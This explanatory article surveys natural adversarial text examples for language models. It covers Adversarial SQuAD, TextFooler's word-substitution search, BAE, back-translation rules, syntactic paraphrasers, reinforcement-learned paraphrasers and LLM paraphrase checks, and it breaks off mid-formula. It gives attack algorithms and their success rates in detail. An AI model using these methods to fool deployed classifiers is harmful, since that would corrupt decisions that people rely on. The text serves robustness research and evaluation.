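# Natural adversarial text examples: model weakness or distribution shift?

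## What a natural adversarial text example is

A natural adversarial text example is a fluent text that a language model answers incorrectly but a competent reader would answer correctly. It is usually a reworded or lightly edited version of a text the same model handled correctly. Researchers have collected such examples since at least 2017, first for small single-task models and later for general-purpose language models. They disagree about what is at fault. The model may lack an ability, its training data may have lacked the relevant cases, or the test may be wrong and the model's answer acceptable.

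An early case, which researchers still use as a benchmark in 2026, comes from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A Wikipedia paragraph about the Super Bowl, the American football championship, says that Peyton Manning played in one at 39, breaking the age record set by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the question-answering model BiDAF answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The right answer is still Elway, because the new sentence is about a different player, number and game, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

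The paragraph and question come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model has to pick out the run of words in the paragraph that answers the question. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap the correct one. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). If a model answers "Broncos" and the correct answer is "Denver Broncos", its precision is 1, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is about 0.67. Papers report the average F1 over all questions, out of 100. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so by this measure the best system was close to human performance.

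Jia and Liang suspected that the systems could answer many of the questions by matching keywords, without understanding what they read. To test this, they wrote a program, AddSent, that builds a distracting sentence from the question. It changes the question's key words, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picks a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, here "Central Park", and combines the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. The program tries the remaining sentences on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The resulting test is called Adversarial SQuAD.

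Across sixteen published models and 1,000 questions, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A milder version adds one approved sentence at random, without trying it on the model first, and every model still scored between 30 and 56. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, 96.6% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence. People did much better, but their scores also fell, from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 89.2 with a random added sentence and 79.5 under full AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of that last drop to the test's design, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and five groups of readers are more likely to produce a careless mistake than one. They also checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand and found only one added sentence that a reader could take as an answer to the question.

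### The definition, and why text is harder than images

Let f be a model, x an input to it (the original) and x′ a reworded or edited version (the rewrite). Write O(x) for the correct answer to x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call O a labelling oracle, and in practice it stands for the judgement of competent human readers. Then x′ is an adversarial example for f when

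f(x) = O(x),  O(x′) = O(x)  and  f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The condition on f(x) excludes questions the model already gets wrong. The condition O(x′) = O(x) makes x′ a label-preserving rewrite, which means its correct answer is the same as the original's, even if small details differ.

With images, an attacker can easily keep O(x′) = O(x) by adding noise too faint to see. The picture looks the same, so nobody needs to check whether it still shows a cat. With text, however, any change is visible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, and that changing one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. A person or program therefore has to judge whether the rewritten text still has the same answer.

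This check could be automated with a measure of distance between texts on which a small distance guarantees the same answer, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the whole task. A distance is aligned with the oracle if inputs with the same correct answer always lie closer together than inputs with different ones. Anyone who had an aligned distance could answer every new question correctly by finding the nearest question with a known answer and copying that answer. Automatic methods use similarity scores that are rough substitutes for an aligned distance, so some of the rewrites they accept will have changed the answer.

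The definition above mentions only the answer because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing the correct answer, or change the answer without changing the meaning. The sentence about Jeff Dean adds a new claim to the paragraph, so it changes the meaning but not the answer. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse. If the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), also treats the two properties separately.

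A model can mishandle a small edit in two opposite ways. It is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning has not changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording test questions, gives an example in which rewording a science question changed a model's answer from "Water changes to a gas as it boils" to "Liquid water holds its shape", even though a separate language model had judged the two wordings equivalent. A model is overstable if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang give the example of a model that treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" as equivalent to a sentence about someone called Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) uses the same distinction to divide its tests into edits that should leave the output unchanged and edits that should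 change it.

Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of test images under any alteration up to a fixed size. They then made alterations within that size that people saw as changing one digit into another. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. It disagreed because it kept its original answer, as the guarantee required. The same problem applies to text, where a model that never changed its answer would withstand every label-preserving rewrite but be useless.

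Adversarial SQuAD doesn't quite fit this scheme. The model's answer changes when the correct answer hasn't, which looks like oversensitivity. But Jia and Liang diagnose overstability, because the model treats a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII. The definition covers the failure under either diagnosis.

### What "natural" means

Researchers use "natural" in at least three senses. In the most common everyday sense, a natural text is fluent enough that a person could plausibly have written it. This is what "natural" means when used without qualification. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tests for it by asking readers whether they think a computer altered the text. Their answers depend on context. Morris and colleagues note that "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps Shakespeare's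 meaning, yet a reader would suspect tampering. Adversarial text need not be natural in this sense. Jia and Liang's second program, AddAny, appended ten-word strings of gibberish and lowered the average score of four models to 6.7.

In another, statistical sense, a text is natural if it is likely under the distribution that produced the data. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to turn sentences into points in a continuous space and back. They then searched outwards from a given sentence's point for the nearest point whose sentence changed a classifier's answer. One of their tasks was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Given the premise that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" is a contradiction.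 When the search produced "The man is walking by the dog", one classifier switched to classifying the hypothesis as following from the premise. However, a likely sentence can still have a different correct answer from the original. In the machine translation experiments, the same search turned a couple "sitting on the sidewalk" into a couple who "stand on the bench", which is ordinary English but needs a different translation.

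In the strictest sense, a natural adversarial example occurred in the world and no one edited it to make a model fail. This sense comes from computer vision. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) used "natural adversarial" for unaltered photographs that a model misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement that such a change exist and collected 7,500 ordinary photographs that fooled a standard classifier. Automatic filters and a manual check reduced 81,413 pictures of dragonflies to 80.

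The nearest counterpart in text is *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), which replaced passages in SQuAD and similar datasets with versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Wikipedia's editors had made the changes for their own reasons, and the researchers kept an edited passage only if the correct answer to at least one question still appeared in it. Without further selection, these edits did little harm on SQuAD: none of the sixteen small models tested lost more than about 3% of its F1 score. Selected edits did more harm. When Wu and colleagues gave larger models passages on which the small ones had failed, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on another. Human annotators judged 86% of a sample of 210 failures valid, meaning that a reader could still find the right answer. Natural edits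 that break a model therefore exist but are uncommon, and the size of a reported drop depends heavily on whether researchers selected for failures.

### Distribution shift and weakness

A model is trained on questions and answers from a distribution D and tested on questions and answers from a distribution D′. If D and D′ differ, the test involves a distribution shift. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines robust accuracy as the probability that the model correctly answers a question drawn from D′. This definition applies equally whether D′ comes from a deliberate attack or from a change of source, such as a new dialect or a different website.

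AddSent produces a shift by this definition. Wikipedia paragraphs rarely end with a near copy of the question asked about them, but after AddSent has run, most do. The rewriting changes how often each input x occurs but not the correct answer to x. Somebody who had learned the rule that connects a paragraph and question to the correct answer, and could apply it to any paragraph, would do as well on D′ as on D.

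The same example can therefore involve both a distribution shift, which is a property of the inputs, and a model weakness, which concerns what the model does with them. Jia and Liang use both descriptions, saying that their edits introduce out-of-distribution phenomena and listing overstability as a model weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues also use both. Their photographs scored about 50 against the ordinary test set on a standard measure of how much two image collections differ. This is a large shift, since two ordinary sets scored about 1 against each other. People still labelled roughly 90% of the photographs correctly, while one well-known classifier labelled only about 2% correctly.

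The question is whether D contained enough for a model to learn the intended rule. Suppose that in every training paragraph, the sentence sharing the most words with the question is also the one that answers it. Then "find the best-matching sentence" and "find the sentence that answers the question" give identical results throughout training, and nothing in the data favours the second rule. Nor does ordinary training. As *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) notes, standard methods optimise average performance on the training distribution and do not explicitly encourage robustness to a shift. A shortcut that works on D but fails on D′ is therefore not penalised in training, and the failure appears only when somebody tests the model on D′. The case for calling the failure a model weakness is much stronger if D contained enough cases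 to separate the two rules and the model still learned the shortcut.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) named these two possibilities in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. A "dataset weakness", or data gap, is a failure that occurs because the training data lacked examples of the kind tested. A model weakness is an inability that would remain even with sufficient data. They tell the two apart by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, specific set of examples. A third possibility is that the test is faulty, either because the rewrite changed the correct answer or because the scoring marked a correct reply as wrong.

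| Explanation | People reading the rewrites | Extra training data like the rewrites | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weakness | Do about as well as on the originals | Leaves most of the gap open | Fail less only if a new design or training method removes the inability |
| Data gap | Do about as well as on the originals | Closes the gap without harm to scores on the originals | Fail less as their training data covers more kinds of text |
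| Faulty test | Often disagree with the answer key | Helps only by teaching the key's mistakes | Go on "failing", with answers that match people's |

These are tendencies, and a single test can contain failures of every kind. Evidence from human readers is the most direct because it helps show whether the model failed at all. It supports counting errors on Adversarial SQuAD as real failures, but the support is weaker for many automatic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people film and service reviews in which programs had swapped words until a classifier's output changed. The participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.8% of the original reviews but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was 55.4%, little better than chance.

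Extra training data is trickier evidence, because a model may learn the habits of the test in place of the task. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. That looks like a data gap. But when they drew the false answers from a different list and moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the untrained one. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and to distrust Jeff Dean. (Liu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a few hundred examples.)

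The result also depends on which model gets the extra data. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of the ELECTRA model on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD questions and AddSent ones, and counted only exactly correct answers. The small version, with 14 million parameters, rose from 54.0% to 66.6% on AddSent but dropped from 78.2% to 62.9% on ordinary questions. The version with 110 million parameters improved on both, from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary questions. Because the same data had opposite effects on ordinary questions, it is hard to say whether the fault lay in the data or the model without specifying the model. The larger model's gains may be overstated, since AddSent takes its paragraphs from the same portion of SQuAD used to measure the ordinary score, and fine-tuning may have exposed the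 model to some of them.

Added sentences still mislead some models that are far stronger than BiDAF. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. Adding "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" changed one model's answer from smudge cells, which was correct, to teardrop cells. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the altered questions, and neither thought that any correct answer had changed. Nine open-weight models lost between 19 and 32 percentage points, and the one with the best score on the unaltered questions, 77.5%, lost about as much as most of the others. However, the largest of the nine has 27 billion parameters, well short of the leading systems of 2026. Hong and colleagues also chose each sentence for how well it misled another model. On an earlier set of distracting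 sentences, chosen without that step, the same nine models lost 7 to 13 points.

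## How rewritten sentences that make models fail are produced

Every method of producing these examples needs a way to propose new wordings and a way to check that the correct answer has stayed the same. The methods range from swapping one word to writing a whole new text. They also differ in whether they use the model under test to search for wordings, which determines what a reported failure rate means.

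Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, ran several methods on the same film reviews. In one review, the writer can't understand why big-name stars would appear in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to label reviews positive or negative, correctly labelled this one negative.

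### Swapping words

A word substitution attack is an automatic search that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one such attack, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and later researchers often use it as a baseline. TextFooler does not need access to the model's parameters, only the predicted label and the model's confidence in it for each text it submits.

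TextFooler starts by working out which words matter. Write F_Y(X) for the model's confidence in label Y when its input is sentence X, and X∖w for the same sentence without the word w. The importance of w is the confidence that disappears along with it:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Suppose the classifier is 98% confident that the review is negative, and 70% confident once "dullest" is deleted. Then "dullest" has an importance of 0.28. If deleting the word changes the label, the program also adds the gain in confidence for the new label. The program does not replace function words such as "the" and "when", because doing so tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

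The program then takes the most important word and does the following:

1. It collects the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together, and drops any whose cosine similarity to the word is below 0.7.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the sentence before and after, using a network that turns sentences into vectors. Candidates that fall below a similarity threshold go.
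4. It submits the surviving sentences to the model.

If any of these sentences changes the model's label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next most important word. In the sentence about the dullest movie, it replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and RoBERTa's label changed to positive.

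In the reported results, BERT, a 2018 language model that was then among the strongest available, classified 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it, with 16.7% of the words changed. On longer reviews from the film site IMDb, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. On SNLI, a large collection of NLI sentence pairs, it fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The search took about 60 queries to the model for an SNLI pair and more than 1,100 for an IMDb review.

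Jin and colleagues describe three typical defects in TextFooler's rewrites. When a word has several senses, TextFooler may pick a synonym of the wrong one, as when "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money". It can also make a sentence ungrammatical, as when "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Finally, a substitution that is harmless in one task can change the correct answer in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely matter in a film review, but if a premise says that a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running and not that a girl is. People gave the original and the rewrite the same label for 92% of a sample of film reviews and 85% of a sample of SNLI pairs, though later checks of whether such substitutions keep the meaning have been less favourable.

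Other word substitution attacks differ in where they get replacements or how they order them. PWWS, from 2019, takes synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet and orders the replacements by combining each word's importance with the damage its best substitute does. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, get their candidates from BERT itself, which predicts words that fit a given position. BERT-Attack leaves the original word in BERT's input, whereas BAE hides it, and some versions of BAE also insert new words. But a word can fit a position without meaning the same as the word it replaces. BAE changed "dullest" to "liest", which isn't an English word, and RoBERTa again switched to positive. According to Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, BAE added grammatical errors to 92.4% of the reviews, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler.

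### Searching a space of sentences

The search by Zhao and colleagues moves through a continuous space of sentences instead of editing words directly. An inverter I turns a sentence into a vector of 100 numbers, and a generator G turns any such vector back into a sentence. Both learned from SNLI sentences of up to ten words. Nearby vectors should give similar sentences, so a small step in this "latent space" may change several words at once and still produce fluent English. The method looks for

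x\* = G(z\*), where z\* is the vector z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search draws 100 random vectors within a distance of 0.01 from I(x), decodes them into sentences and runs the classifier on each. If no answer changes, it draws another 100 at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Once some sentences change the classifier's answer, it returns the one whose vector is closest to I(x). A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it is about four times faster.

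The search continues until it succeeds, so Zhao and colleagues report how far it went instead of a success rate. The average distance was 0.12 for an NLI classifier with 62.0% accuracy, 0.14 for one with 69.6% and 0.26 for one with 89.0%. The researchers propose using this distance to compare the robustness of models without labelled data.

However, the formula doesn't include the correct label. Zhao and colleagues assume that a rewrite keeps its label if the step is small enough, but this assumption is often wrong. Small steps from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" led to a man playing an acoustic guitar, then an accordion, and eventually to "A man is playing with an elephant." In one NLI pair, the premise describes a man walking among large trees and the hypothesis is that he is lost in the woods. When the search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", the most accurate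 classifier changed its answer from neutral to contradiction, and many readers would agree with the new answer.

Stronger classifiers make this worse because the search has to move further from the original sentence to change their answers. In a small study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged that 81% of the rewrites that changed a weaker classifier's answer were similar to the originals, compared with 58% for the strongest classifier. A changed answer from a stronger classifier is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake.

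### Paraphrase models

Machine translation can also produce rewrites. A sentence translated from English into Portuguese or French and back often returns in slightly different words. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used this round trip to find "semantically equivalent adversaries", paraphrases that change a model's prediction.

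Their translation models supply P(x′|x), the probability that the round trip turns sentence x into x′. One might treat a high probability as a sign of a good paraphrase, but the raw numbers aren't comparable between sentences. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post about the work, explains that all the possible paraphrases of a sentence share a total probability of 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, each of them gets a small share. Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

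S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Suppose two paraphrases each have a probability of 0.01. If the first one's original sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.02, the paraphrase scores 0.5. If the second one's original comes back unchanged with probability 0.5, the paraphrase scores only 0.02. The program counts a paraphrase x′ as equivalent to the original x if its score S is at least a threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers which paraphrases were equivalent and chose the τ that best separated those from the rest. That τ was 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is about a thousand times less likely than the unchanged sentence.

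To attack a model, the program generates paraphrases of an input and submits them until one changes the prediction or the score falls below τ. It never uses the model's confidence, so unlike TextFooler, it doesn't adjust its search when a failed paraphrase comes close to changing the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turn individual failures into general rules. BiDAF, the question-answering model that Jia and Liang misled with a sentence about Jeff Dean, correctly answered "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" with "chum salmon". When the question began with "What's", it answered "keta". The program finds the shortest stretch of text that changed, such as "What is" to "What's", and proposes more general versions by replacing particular words with grammatical categories. One of these rules contracts "is" after "what", "who" or "whom". The program applies each rule to a whole set of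 questions and keeps it only if at least 90% of the rewritten questions count as equivalent to the originals. This removes the rule that changes every "What" to "Which", because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?" The program then selects a small set of the remaining rules that covers as many failures as possible with little overlap, and a person decides which rules expose real bugs.

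The contraction rule made BiDAF wrong on 70 questions that it had previously answered correctly, about 1% of the total. Adding a second question mark caused 202 such errors, or 3%. For example, when "How long is the Rhine?" became "How long is the Rhine??", the model's answer changed from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000".

As Nie points out, these percentages depend on both how often a rule applies and how often it causes an error when it does. Changing "color" to "colour" in questions about pictures made 2.2% of a model's correct answers wrong. If only 2.2% of the questions it had answered correctly contain the word "color", the rule causes an error every time it applies.

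One of the rules for sentiment classifiers changes "movie" to "film". It would turn "this movie" into "this film" in the example review, which clearly preserves the label. Yet the rule made a small sentiment classifier wrong on 2% of the sentences it had previously got right. One was "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked", which the classifier labelled positive after "movie" was changed to "film".

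The 26 people with machine learning training who checked the rules accepted about 17 out of 20 for sentiment but only about 9 out of 20 for questions about pictures. One problem is that the score penalizes changes of preposition too little, so it allowed a rule that turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" Translation also tends to preserve sentence structure, and the method works only on single sentences.

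Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence to fit a grammatical structure that the user chooses. They used more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence came from a set of Czech texts with English versions, and the other was a machine translation of the Czech into English. An automatic parser labelled each sentence with its grammatical structure. During training, the network received one sentence and the structure of its partner, and learned to produce the partner.

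The user supplies only a template, which is the top two levels of the parse, and a second network fills in the rest. In the experiments, a template with an opening prepositional phrase followed by a subject and a verb turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but got the rewrite wrong.

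Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased each sentence using ten random templates and filtered out paraphrases that differed too much from the original. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. They broke 41.8% of sentences from film reviews and 33.8% of sentence pairs from an NLI dataset. Ordinary back-translation, which mostly swaps words and keeps the structure, broke about 20% of each. In a sample of the template paraphrases, crowdworkers gave 77% the same label as the original.

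The typical defect comes from forcing a sentence into a structure that doesn't suit it. Given one template, the network turned the reasonable sentence "With the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything." In other cases, it dropped a clause that the template had no room for.

### Generators trained against a model

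The paraphrasers described so far use no information about the model under test. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphraser to exploit a particular classifier's weaknesses, using a method they call targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning (TPRL). In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

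They started with FLAN-T5, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on about 77,000 pairs of paraphrases, selected so that the two sentences in a pair had similar meanings but different words and word order. It then paraphrased texts from the classifier's own training data. For an original x with the correct label y, a paraphrase x′ earned the reward

r = 0.5 × (1 − p(y|x′)) + 0.5 × MI(x, x′)

where p(y|x′) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. MI, for mutual implication, measures whether the two sentences follow from each other. An NLI model estimates the probability that x′ follows from x and the probability that x follows from x′, and MI is the average of the two. Kassem and Saad preferred this to ordinary similarity scores, which rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close. A further penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from the paraphraser it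 started as.

Under this formula, a paraphrase that preserves less meaning can score higher if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label enough. A faithful paraphrase with an MI of 0.95 that leaves the classifier 90% confident in the right label scores 0.525, while a looser one with an MI of 0.6 that lowers that confidence to 10% scores 0.75. Kassem and Saad therefore removed paraphrases with an MI below 0.5 before using the rest as training data.

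Before the generator was trained with reinforcement learning, five classifiers were right on 63% to 90% of its paraphrases. Afterwards, they were right on only 35% to 42%. Some rewrites keep the original meaning. For example, "William shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" became a sentence in which he is "the only bright spot of the movie". Other rewrites change the meaning. A review of *The Bourne Identity* ended by saying that a fresh take on familiar ideas is always possible, but the rewrite ended "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is close to the opposite. Against one classifier, the generator failed to learn any effective strategy.

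In a human check of film-review sentences, 72% of TPRL's rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 51.5% of those from Iyyer and colleagues' network. The check covered only 36 sentences from TPRL and 33 from the network. Iyyer and colleagues themselves found a much higher figure, 77%, for the same kind of text, so estimates of how many rewrites are valid evidently depend a good deal on who checks them and how.

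*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) went further and generated new texts instead of rewriting existing sentences. The method first estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision and keeps the most influential fifth. It then trains GPT-2, an early text generator, on sequences that each contain the influential words, the label and the full text. After training, the researchers give GPT-2 the influential words from a text together with the wrong label, and it writes a new text to match. This is meant to put words that usually push the classifier towards one label into a text whose correct label is different.

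In one example, the premise is that the music group Kobo Town is based in Toronto, Ontario. GPT-2 generated the hypothesis "Kobo Town is based in Canada", which plainly follows, but the classifier mislabeled it. Such a text is adversarial only in a loose sense, because it has no original version that the model answered correctly. People also have to supply the correct label, since there is no original to copy it from.

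For NLI, people judged 89% of the texts from the method's better version natural, compared with 57% for TextFooler. However, these texts fooled the target classifier only 27% of the time, compared with 57% for TextFooler. On a classifier that neither method had used during its search, the rates were much closer, at 42% for the method and 46% for TextFooler. Much of TextFooler's advantage, at least on this task, therefore came from fitting its edits to one model.

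### Large language models with a validity check

In 2025 and 2026, the usual method has been to ask a large language model for a paraphrase and then check the result. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applied this method to 53,966 benchmark questions, and the paraphrasing model refused only 31 of them. A current language model could easily rewrite the example review as "I can't believe actors this famous agreed to be in such a boring film", which changes almost every word but keeps the complaint.

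Checks that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning vary in strictness. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase each mathematical problem while preserving every number, formula and constraint. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and requested a new paraphrase if they differed. This catches a missing or altered number but not a change in what the numbers refer to. For example, it would accept "Ben has 5 apples and Ann has 3" as a paraphrase of "Ann has 5 apples and Ben has 3".

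Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a stricter procedure for factual and mathematical questions. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question with a different structure or tone, and kept only those that passed three checks. First, a filter removed paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, to exclude trivial edits. An LLM judge then decided whether the paraphrase and the original asked for exactly the same information. Finally, an NLI model checked that each question followed from the other, with a threshold of 0.75.

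When people judged about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, they agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. These figures are much better than those for TextFooler or TPRL, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and questions differ. The remaining errors still matter because the effects are also small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the thirteen models that Faghih and colleagues tested lost between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points on average when given the paraphrases as well as the originals. If even a few percent of the paraphrases changed the problem, they could account for a noticeable part of the loss.

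GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was one of the models tested, so its judgments may not be independent. A model that misreads a question might write a faulty paraphrase and then approve it for the same reason. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several judges and reached the same conclusions, which makes this less of a worry for their results. Smaller projects may not have that safeguard. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, both to paraphrase school science questions and to answer them.

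### Human writers

People can also write adversarial examples. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether they do it better than programs, under the same restriction as TextFooler. They asked 43 crowdworkers to replace individual words in film reviews, without adding or deleting any, until RoBERTa's label changed. The workers had to preserve each review's meaning and grammar. After every attempt they saw the new prediction, and colours showed which words affected it most.

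The participants changed the model's label on 48.8% of 170 reviews when required to keep the meaning and grammar, down from 86% without that requirement. TextFooler changed the label on 99.4% of the same reviews and BAE on 43.0%. The study also included Genetic, which repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidate texts, and SememePSO, which picks substitutes that share basic units of meaning with the original word. A separate group of people then rated every version for naturalness and sentiment on scales from 1 (very unnatural or very negative) to 5.

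| Version of the example review | Change in the sentence | RoBERTa's label | Naturalness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Crowdworker | "boggles" to "amazes", "dullest" to "simplest" | Positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| TextFooler | "dullest" to "neatest" | Positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| BAE | "dullest" to "liest" | Positive | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| SememePSO | "dullest" to "deepest" | Positive | 4.3 | 1.0 |
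| Genetic | "name" to "naming", "movies" to "cinema", "ever seen" to "always observed" | Negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |

People rated the whole review, and the rest of it left no doubt about the writer's opinion, so their sentiment ratings did not match the praise in "one of the neatest movies". A word substitution attack can thus replace a word with something like its opposite without changing the correct label, if the text is long enough.

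Across all the reviews, 58% of the crowdworkers' successful rewrites kept the sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and between 82% and 86% for the other three programs. Given the success rates, this means the crowdworkers produced a rewrite that both fooled the model and kept the sentiment for roughly 28% of reviews, compared with roughly 92% for TextFooler. Among the successful rewrites that kept the sentiment, the crowdworkers' and the programs' versions did not differ significantly in naturalness.

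However, the crowdworkers needed far fewer queries. A successful rewrite took them 10.9 on average, excluding those needed to colour the words, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar balance between people and programs in a freer task, where people could rewrite a sentence however they liked. People and the translation method each found an equivalent sentence that changed a sentiment classifier's answer in about a quarter of cases. When people instead chose from the method's five best suggestions, the figure rose to a third.

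Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, looked more closely at which words people choose. All the attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On average, a crowdworker's substitute was a little over half as common in the classifier's training data as the word it replaced, while TextFooler's was about a twelfth as common. People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except Genetic.

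If an attack systematically chooses words that are rare in the classifier's training data, it introduces a distribution shift into the test. The resulting errors may then reflect gaps in that data, even though the sentences look like close paraphrases. The human-generated examples involve much less of this shift, and RoBERTa still got many of them wrong.

People can change more than single words. Several large datasets consist of questions that people wrote to make a model fail, though these questions are new rather than rewritten.

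### Searching for failures and sampling paraphrases

TextFooler and the latent-space method search for a wording on which the model fails, using the model's answers to decide when to stop or where to look next. *Same Question, Different Answers* instead samples paraphrases without using the model's answers, then tests the model on them. Both approaches yield a "failure rate", but for a search it is the share of inputs for which a failing wording was found, while for sampling it is the share of paraphrases the model gets wrong.

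The difference is easiest to see with a single problem. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues define the accessibility of a problem, A, as the probability that a model answers it correctly when the wording is a random draw from reasonable equivalent ones. The chance of a failure on one random wording is 1 − A. The chance of at least one failure in k independent draws is

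1 − A^k

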